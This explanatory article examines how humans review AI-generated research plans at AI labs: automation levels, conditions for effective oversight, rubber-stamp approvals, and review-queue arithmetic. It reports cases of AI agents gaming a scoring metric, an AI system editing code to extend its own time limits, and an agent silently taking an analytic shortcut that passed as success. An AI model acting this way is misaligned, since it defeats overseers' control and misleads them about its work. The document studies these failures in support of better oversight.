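# Human review of AI-generated research plans under volume and competitive pressure

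## How AI systems do research and where people approve it

In human review of AI-generated research plans, a person examines the research an AI system proposes, then accepts, changes or rejects it. For most of the history of AI there was little to review, because people directed every step of the work themselves. This has changed within about two years at the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, now use their current models to do much of the work of building the next ones. Their employees set the direction and remain responsible for approving the work.

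This labour is done by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search, with little or no step-by-step instruction. A research plan is a proposal that sets out the question to pursue, the experiments to run, the resources to use, and how to judge the result. It may fill ten pages or two lines of a chat window, and either a person or an agent may write it. An approval point is a moment when work must wait for a person's agreement. A company might put one before an expensive training run, before new code joins the shared codebase, or before a model goes on sale. Between approval points, an agent can work for hours without a person following each step.

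### An experiment that agents designed

In April 2026 Anthropic left a group of AI agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A small "teacher" model judges answers and a larger "student" model learns from those judgements, but the teacher is worse at the task than the student could be. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the set-up as a stand-in for a future in which humans, as the weak teachers, have to supervise machines more capable than they are.

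The score for any method is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's best result − teacher's result)

The "best result" is what the student achieves after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student could reach 80% but gets only 65% under the teacher's guidance. The method has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap.

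Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap, Anthropic reported. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, access to a server that scored its attempts, and a forum for sharing findings with the other copies. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the copies had recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

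Some of the gap between 23% and 97% comes from hours worked, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only about 110 hours. The result is also narrow. The student model had about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the teacher half a billion, which is tiny by current standards. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the company's use of its own models, Anthropic concedes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-sized models. The agents also found ways to raise the score without doing what the researchers wanted, and according to Anthropic's technical account, nobody on the team had anticipated some of them.

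People chose the problem and created the rubric for scoring the answers, while the agents designed every experiment. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic repeated the exercise on other problems, having Claude train models by itself to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### The steps of the cycle

Most research on AI goes through the same steps as that experiment. Somebody chooses a question, plans experiments that could answer it, writes the code, runs it, interprets the results, and uses them to decide what to build or release. The answer usually raises another question, and the cycle starts again. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work at a leading AI company much more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. The list is modeled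 on O\*NET, the database that economists use to describe American jobs.

People have kept more control over choosing the research question than over any other step. Agents can suggest questions, but Anthropic still considers Claude much worse than skilled humans at choosing goals. People give their approval at this step by deciding which question to pursue. When a manager supplies the question, as happened in April, there is no agent proposal to approve at this step.

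The division of labour between humans and AI in planning experiments has become hard to define. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the idea from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. This selection favours the models because the human's choice had room for improvement in every case. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time.

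Tests by outsiders have produced weaker results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on their own organisation's regular work, which includes planning research projects and graphic design, and the two best models averaged 65%. An agent's plan may therefore be excellent or poor, and reviewers can't tell which from the April result. The person at this step may approve each experiment in turn or, as Anthropic did, only the problem and the measure of success.

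Agents have taken over coding more completely than any other step of research. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. Engineers now direct and review more than they type, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

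The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic suspects is also somewhat high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things and need not agree, but the eightfold figure is a poor starting point for estimating how much faster research goes.

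Agents also launch experiments, watch for problems, and adjust and rerun them. Anthropic gives every new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold figure does not carry over to real training runs. Running an experiment now takes almost none of a person's time, but it still uses computing capacity, which is limited and expensive, so the natural thing for people to approve at this step is a budget.

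In the next stage, interpretation, agents can analyse results, write them up and check published ones. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings from its code and data, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic still thinks people are better at knowing which results to trust. In the April experiment, for example, a person who approved the winning method on its score alone would have expected it to work on large models, but it did not transfer cleanly. Anthropic concludes that the hard part of such research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without gaming them.

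Finally, people use the findings to decide whether to build on a method, train a larger model with it, or release a product. At Anthropic, the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, so in practice the end of one research cycle is the first approval point of the next.

### The automation scale

The difference between doing research with an AI system's help and approving research the system has done is one of degree. Epoch AI's list of tasks comes with a 0-to-5 scale for it.

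| Level | Name | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The same work in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large pieces of the task, under close direction | Makes the decisions and fits the pieces together |
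| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for approval. At level 3, a person directs each piece of the work and knows the method because they largely chose it. At level 4, the person supervises and approves the work but need not have worked out the method, and may first see it in the finished output.

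A case from Anthropic fits the description of level 4 well. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the single obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. The engineer could see that the jobs had stopped crashing, but would have had to retrace at least part of the search to know why the fix worked or whether it might break something else.

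### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index based on Epoch AI's scale, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher. Subtracting the 26% leaves well over half at "collaborates" (level 3), where a person still makes the decisions.

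The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level.

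Claude therefore did much of the rating of its own share of the work. The figure may still be right, but a systematic error in how Claude reads such records could affect both the investigation and the ratings. The scale's boundaries are also imprecise, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A count of tasks above a threshold can jump when many tasks cross it at about the same time, even if each has changed only a little. So the rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how abruptly daily work changed, though the direction of the change is much harder to doubt.

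Claude can receive a high rating without choosing what to research. Repairing a crashed training run, for example, can be rated level 4 on a project that people chose and planned. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind the index as a shift toward AI systems making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take.

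Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, complained in *When AI Builds AI* that information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor these and other measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

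### Other laboratories

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. On September 6, 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The company counts 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace; people still decide what needs doing.

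Laboratories outside the AI industry use these systems too, though more often as assistants than as agents. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the system to propose one, but once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the system to criticise or refine it. They followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the system to clarify, check or revise its output, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The chat records cannot show how often they checked answers at the bench or against the literature.

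## What separates real review from a rubber stamp

An approval point guarantees only that somebody agreed before the work continued. The signature looks the same whether that person worked through the whole experiment or never opened the file. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel, Du and Eyal, 2026) makes this point about laboratories in general, arguing that the difficulty lies more in keeping scientists meaningfully engaged with systems they can't easily see into than in keeping them present.

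*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking an agent's output for errors. It separates the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can employ enough qualified reviewers and still skip the review to save time or money. The important quantity is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets.

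### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what has to be true of the person doing the overseeing. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to see what would avert it.
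- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

A reviewer needs all four conditions, though how much of each depends on the setting. Suppose an agent proposes to test whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but the test questions also appear in the training data. The model could score well by remembering the answers, so its score wouldn't show whether the method works. A reviewer who lacks any one of the four can approve this plan.

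A reviewer without causal power can spot the overlap and object, but the objection changes nothing because the run has already started or the team logs objections and carries on. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example. An agent can also undo a reviewer's control after the approval. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who had approved the plan because of that limit would have had less control than they thought.

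A reviewer who can stop the run, has enough time and wants to get it right still lacks epistemic access if they don't know what is in the training data, perhaps because they have read only the agent's own summary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

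Passi and Singh observed a similar case in a computational biology laboratory. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. They had full power to reject the work, but they saw no reason to until they went back over the agent's steps and found the shortcut.

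A lapse of self-control is more ordinary. The reviewer knows what contaminated test data looks like, but this is the fortieth plan of the day and they read the relevant paragraph without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from wandering.

Finally, the reviewer may see the overlap, have the power to stop the run, and approve it anyway because their own team needs a result by Friday. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who must both check an AI system for unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates. A research manager who approves plans for their own project is in much the same position.

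These four would look like identical approvals in a log, but they need different remedies. For example, training the reviewer does not help if nobody acts on a refusal.

### The counterfactual test

A rubber stamp is an approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the work was sound. To apply the test, imagine the same plan with a serious flaw in it and ask whether the same reviewer, on the same day, would have stopped it. Put as probabilities, an approval is informative to the extent that

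P(approve | plan is sound) > P(approve | plan is flawed)

and it is a rubber stamp when the two are equal. Nothing in this requires laziness or bad faith. A conscientious reviewer who reads every word of a plan they can't follow is still rubber-stamping it.

Whether a review is real or a rubber stamp also depends on the flaw. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Because the same group missed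 nearly all the defects on one task and caught most of them on another, it makes little sense to call a review process "real" without saying which faults it can catch.

Participants were poor judges of their own performance. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they dealt with the defect). Visible activity was also a weak guide to effective oversight. Participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, which would fit with more reading and thinking.

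They also spent longer on those tasks, an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they missed the defect. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that they would have caught the other defects by looking for another five minutes.

The experiment used small programs with known right answers, and most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Research plans are harder to judge, but the people who approve them at leading companies are also more expert. Expertise helped in the experiment, where advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

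### What an approval rate leaves out

A reviewer's approval rate is the easiest statistic to collect, but it can't show whether the review is real. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 plans, 20 of them flawed, and each approves 970. The first reads carefully and refuses 30 plans, including 16 of the flawed ones, while the second refuses 30 at random and catches an average of 0.6 flawed plans.

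| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Flawed plans refused | 16 of 20 | 0.6 of 20 |
| Sound plans refused | 14 of 980 | 29.4 of 980 |
| Flawed plans approved | 4 | 19.4 |
| Flawed share of approved plans | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The random reviewer rejects 30 plans but is still strictly a rubber stamp, because a flawed plan has the same 97% chance of approval as a sound one. Approved plans are therefore no less likely to be flawed than submitted ones. More than half the time, a reviewer like this would catch no flawed plans.

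*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. This approach separates how well a person can tell faulty from sound and how readily they raise the alarm. An approval rate mixes the two. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the plans, but so would someone who rejected 20 at random.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Some official guidance on algorithms treats a high approval rate as a warning sign, but Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that more frequent overriding wouldn't fix the problem. People also override algorithms that were right, and a reviewer under pressure to look independent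 can refuse a few more plans without reviewing any of them more carefully.

Better evidence takes more work to collect. The most direct method is to add plans with known flaws to the review queue. If somebody added ten flawed plans of the same difficulty, the careful reviewer would stop about eight and the random reviewer would usually stop none.

Asking reviewers for their reasons also helps. The careful reviewer can point to the contaminated test set, while the random reviewer would have to make something up. Reasons are useful for approvals as well as refusals, especially what the reviewer checked and what would have changed their mind. But a plausible paragraph of reasons is now very easy to produce, which weakens this method.

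Changes to plans may be the most neglected evidence of real review. A good reviewer often gets faults corrected before signing, so the best reviewer in a company might eventually approve every plan. Comparing the first and final versions of a plan would show whether the experiment improved. Counting edits would be a crude measure because it would include trivial changes, such as a new title.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking work after approval and comparing defect rates across levels of review. If approved plans turn out to be flawed as often as plans nobody looked at, the review added nothing. They expect this comparison to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight at a company. It can also mislead, because a sensible company sends its riskiest work to its closest reviewers, whose record may then look worse than it should. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*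 (2026), a survey, similarly recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems and how well they intervene, not just whether an approval button exists.

### Hard cases

When an experienced researcher glances at a plan for ten seconds, sees that it is fine and approves it, this is real review if she would have noticed a serious flaw in that time. Sterz and colleagues likewise accept that a split-second decision can be genuine, as when someone hits the stop button on a factory robot that is about to injure a worker.

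In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, the lead researcher, Ryo, looked at a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that pattern is missing, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and someone who knows this can spot it at a glance. But the agent could also label every moment of the movement one video frame off, because some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and the plot would still look right. A ten-second look may therefore be a real check for the first fault but only a rubber stamp for the second, and experts can't tell which it is unless they have thought about what they would miss.

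A reviewer with too many plans might carefully read a random 100 of the 1,000 and approve the other 900 unread. Those 900 approvals are rubber stamps. With the careful reviewer's catch rate of 80%, this person would stop only 1.6 of the 20 flawed plans on average.

The arrangement still has some value, because the sample shows roughly how often plans are flawed and what tends to be wrong with them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over time and changes the system. Reading a random tenth of the plans is a reasonable form of systemic oversight, but at this scale it is noisy, with nearly a one-in-five chance of finding no flawed plan. It becomes misleading if the 900 unread plans carry the same signature as the 100 that were read.

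If a reviewer understands a plan but cannot refuse it, their approval is a rubber stamp, because the work would have gone ahead anyway. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the related point that an agent asking for approval after it has done something irreversible is only notifying the person, who is no longer in control. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

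Losing power may also affect reviewers' understanding. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They may have felt less knowledgeable without knowing less, but people who can't act on what they read have little reason to read closely.

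Sterz and colleagues count an option as real even if it is unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. So a reviewer who could stop an expensive training run but dreads the consequences still has causal power, and the problem is their intentions or incentives.

**A person who can refuse but does not understand** is either the random reviewer again or somebody who approves everything. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done. They say this problem is so common because it is easier for a developer to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of the agent's work.

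A large company can easily have both an engineer who understands the plan and an executive who can refuse it. Together they meet the definition of oversight only if the engineer's objections reach the executive and the executive acts on them.

### When a nominal check does harm

Green's main argument is that a rubber stamp can be worse than no check at all. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies ask for, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them.

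Officials permit a tool that they know makes mistakes, on condition that a person checks its output. If that person can't catch the mistakes, the tool remains permitted and appears to have a safeguard that doesn't work. One of Green's examples is the Eric Loomis case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm.

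The problem involves blame as well as legitimacy. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for human operators who absorb the blame for an accident they had limited control over, and so protect the technological system. The phrase refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Management had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error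 in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention stopped at them and missed the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues help explain why this is unfair. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked epistemic access, and so does anyone who signs research plans they cannot judge, which means they take the blame without being morally responsible. Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who supervise AI agents, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against "scapegoating" them for failures that are often outside their control. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions,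 holds that adding a human to a decision should not be used to deflect accountability for it.

Even a weak check may do some good. A reviewer who only skims will probably notice a plan that asks for a hundred times the usual computing budget. An engineer may take more care over a proposal if a colleague will see it. If something goes wrong, investigators can question the person who approved the plan. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for the human besides correcting errors, including providing accountability and adding friction.

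There is some evidence that people can oversee automated systems, so a blanket claim that they can't would be too strong. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which human operators caught such systems' errors, and Green acknowledges a study in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

The benefits of review depend on how the check works. Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable can make reviewers more attentive, but that it can backfire if they have to file a report after every refusal, because approving is then easier. Review deters people only while they believe the reviewer might catch them, and the same belief also gives a faulty process legitimacy it hasn't earned.

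In the example of 1,000 plans, a little misplaced confidence cancels the benefit of the random reviewer. With no review, the laboratory would run 20 flawed plans. If it trusts the random reviewer and therefore runs 4% more plans, it will on average run more than 20 flawed ones. With the careful reviewer, it could run nearly five times as many plans and still run fewer flawed ones than with no review.

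## When plans arrive faster than people can read them

At half an hour per plan, the careful reviewer in the last example would need 500 hours to read all 1,000. Over a year, that is about ten hours a week, which one person could fit around other duties. If agents produced the same 1,000 plans in a week, no reviewer could read them all that carefully, however expert or conscientious. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

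### Demand, capacity and use

Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight a process needs "oversight demand". A company has an oversight gap when it leaves part of this demand unmet, either because it lacks capacity or because it doesn't use the capacity it has.

Suppose a team's plans need 1,800 minutes of review a day. Its reviewers have 600 minutes available but spend 200 of them on meetings and their own experiments, so the plans get 400 minutes and the gap is 1,400. Hiring more reviewers could close most of that. The other 200 minutes have nothing to do with hiring, because the company already employs people who could do the work and has them doing something else. (Minutes are a crude unit, since somebody can spend an hour on a plan without understanding it.)

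The distinction matters because much of the good news about automation concerns capacity. When agents take over coding and running experiments, researchers have more time to check things. Chan and colleagues list this as one way automation could narrow the gap, but add in a footnote that researchers may spend the time making models more capable, which would increase demand. To find out which happens, they suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their working hours, with a category for reviewing AI output. Such software would miss time spent working out, on the walk home, what is wrong with an experiment, and it can't measure how hard anyone is thinking.

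Automation could also narrow the gap by producing better tools for checking, or agents that make fewer mistakes than people do.

Automating AI research could widen the gap between how much review is needed and how much people can do. Agents work faster than people, so they produce more experiments, code and decisions per day for someone to review. Their errors may be harder to notice, and some results may rest on mathematics that the reviewers have never seen. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that comes from working on it by hand. If faster progress makes each new model a bigger jump than the last, the decision to train it also deserves more scrutiny.

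Nobody has measured the net effect. Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in demand, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for safety. How many minutes of review a plan needs is therefore a judgement, and a company that is falling behind on reviews can appear to catch up by lowering that number, for example to ten minutes.

### The arithmetic of a review team

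Suppose five qualified reviewers can each spend two hours a day reviewing research plans, a total of 600 minutes. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, they can handle 20 plans a day. If agents submit 60 plans a day, each gets 10 minutes. If they submit 200, each gets 3 minutes, about enough to read the summary of a ten-page plan and glance at the budget. These figures optimistically assume that reviewers are as attentive to the last plan as to the first.

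Utilisation is the share of the team's capacity that the incoming work would take up:

utilisation = (plans per day × minutes per plan) ÷ minutes available per day

Ten plans a day put this team at 50%, 20 plans at 100%, and 60 plans at 300%.

Delays become serious well before reviewers reach 100% of their capacity, because plans arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. On a quiet day the reviewers run out of plans, and they can't save the spare time for later. After a busy day, they can clear the backlog only with the capacity left over from normal work. If a team can review 20 plans a day and usually gets 16, it can clear a burst of 20 extra plans in five days. If it usually gets 19, the same burst takes 20 days.

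Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average effect. Treat the five reviewers as one very fast reviewer who finishes a plan every six minutes on average, and let the arrivals and the review times vary at random. The average number of plans waiting or under review is then

utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Plans per day | Utilisation | Plans waiting or under review | Average delay, in review time |
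|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 19.8 | 99% | 99 | 10 hours |

The team reviews for only two hours a day, so ten hours of review time takes a full working week. Going from 16 plans a day to 19.8 adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the average delay twenty times longer. Treating the five reviewers as one underestimates delays when there are few plans to review, but it makes little difference near full load. Delays could be longer than these estimates if agents submit plans in bunches, for example when several copies of a model run overnight and finish before the reviewers arrive.

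Above 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. If 60 plans arrive each day and the team has time to review 20, it falls 40 plans further behind every day. By the end of a five-day week it has 200 unread plans, which would take ten working days to review even if no more arrived.

A team in this position has to let plans wait, shorten its reviews, read only a sample, refuse some plans, or add reviewers. Adding reviewers is the most obvious option, but reviewing 60 plans a day at the original standard would take 15 people, and reviewing 200 would take 50. The reviewers would have to be able to judge AI research, and most companies would rather have people with that skill doing research.

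Letting plans wait preserves the quality of review, but agents sit idle and plans go out of date. Refusing work could be useful, because a limit of 20 submissions a day would make each research group decide which of its agents' ideas deserved a reviewer's time. But that decision is itself a review, and if the group leaves it to the agent that wrote the plans, the limit only moves the problem from the reviewers to the group.

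The choice between shorter reviews and sampling depends on what kinds of flaws the plans have. Suppose a 30-minute review catches 80% of flawed plans, as the careful reviewer did. Fully reviewing 20 of the 60 plans, chosen at random, would then catch about 27% of the flawed ones. Ten-minute reviews of all 60 plans would do better if they caught more than 27%. That seems likely for flaws that show up in the budget or the stated question, and much less likely for test questions hidden in the training data. The team could also spend five minutes on every plan and the remaining 300 minutes on full reviews of the ten most worrying, but this works only if five minutes is enough to tell which plans are worrying.

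Shortening reviews also appeals to a team under pressure because it is hard to see from outside. An approval looks the same whether the review took three minutes or thirty. The alternatives are easier to notice, since a backlog is visible to everyone waiting in it, refusals and new hires leave records, and an honest sample leaves most plans marked as unread.

### Why review becomes the tempting thing to cut

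Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it describes how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The part that isn't accelerated limits the overall speedup. If review takes 20% of a research cycle and everything else becomes instantaneous, the cycle is only five times faster.

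Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with eight spent on planning, coding and running experiments and two on review. Halving the review time shortens the cycle to nine days, so the team completes cycles 11% faster. If agents then do everything except review ten times faster, the eight days shrink to 0.8 and the cycle takes 2.8 days, 71% of which is review. Halving the review time now shortens the cycle to 1.8 days, which is 56% faster. Removing review entirely would have made the cycle 25% faster before automation, and would now make it 250% faster.

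The cut saves one day and gives up the same amount of checking in both cases, but the saved day adds far more cycles after automation. Over 250 working days, halving the review would have let the team complete about 28 cycles instead of 25 before automation. After automation, it lets them complete 139 instead of 89. A manager who would never have given up a day of review for three extra cycles a year might well do it for fifty, especially if a rival is doing the same.

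Reviewers would have more work even if they halved the time they spend on each review. If review keeps one person busy for the full two days, the original 25 cycles took 50 days of that person's year. At one day each, the 139 faster cycles would take 139 days, nearly three times as many.

This example exaggerates the pressure in some ways. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and if the other steps are only twice as fast, halving the review time gives a 20% gain. Applying Amdahl's law here also assumes that the steps follow one another without delays between them. If experiments have to wait for computing capacity, a plan approved a day earlier may just wait an extra day for it. Researchers can also work on other projects while they wait for approval, so the company loses less than the project does, although those other projects will add to the same reviewers' workload.

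Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own organisation and gives the bottleneck in human code review as an example. It has the same problem outside engineering, where employees working with its models have come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Anthropic doesn't give figures for how long reviews take or how much work is waiting. The growth in code, at least, extends well beyond one company. Anthropic reports that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about a billion code commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

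### What happened to review in open-source projects

No leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand the work their agents produce, though Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. This could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, or that people are looking less closely. Bodkin and colleagues consider such intervention rates the closest available measure of understanding, but object that someone can tell an agent to try again because its output failed, without understanding the code. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

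For better data, the researchers turned to open-source AI projects, where code review is public. They studied 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Contributors propose changes through pull requests, which other people can review and comment on before somebody merges them into the shared code. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-assisted changes by the traces some tools leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests had such traces, but the true share is higher because many tools leave none.

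Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. It rose by 202% among those with detectable AI use and by 132% among those without, so either many in the second group were using AI undetected or something else was also increasing output.

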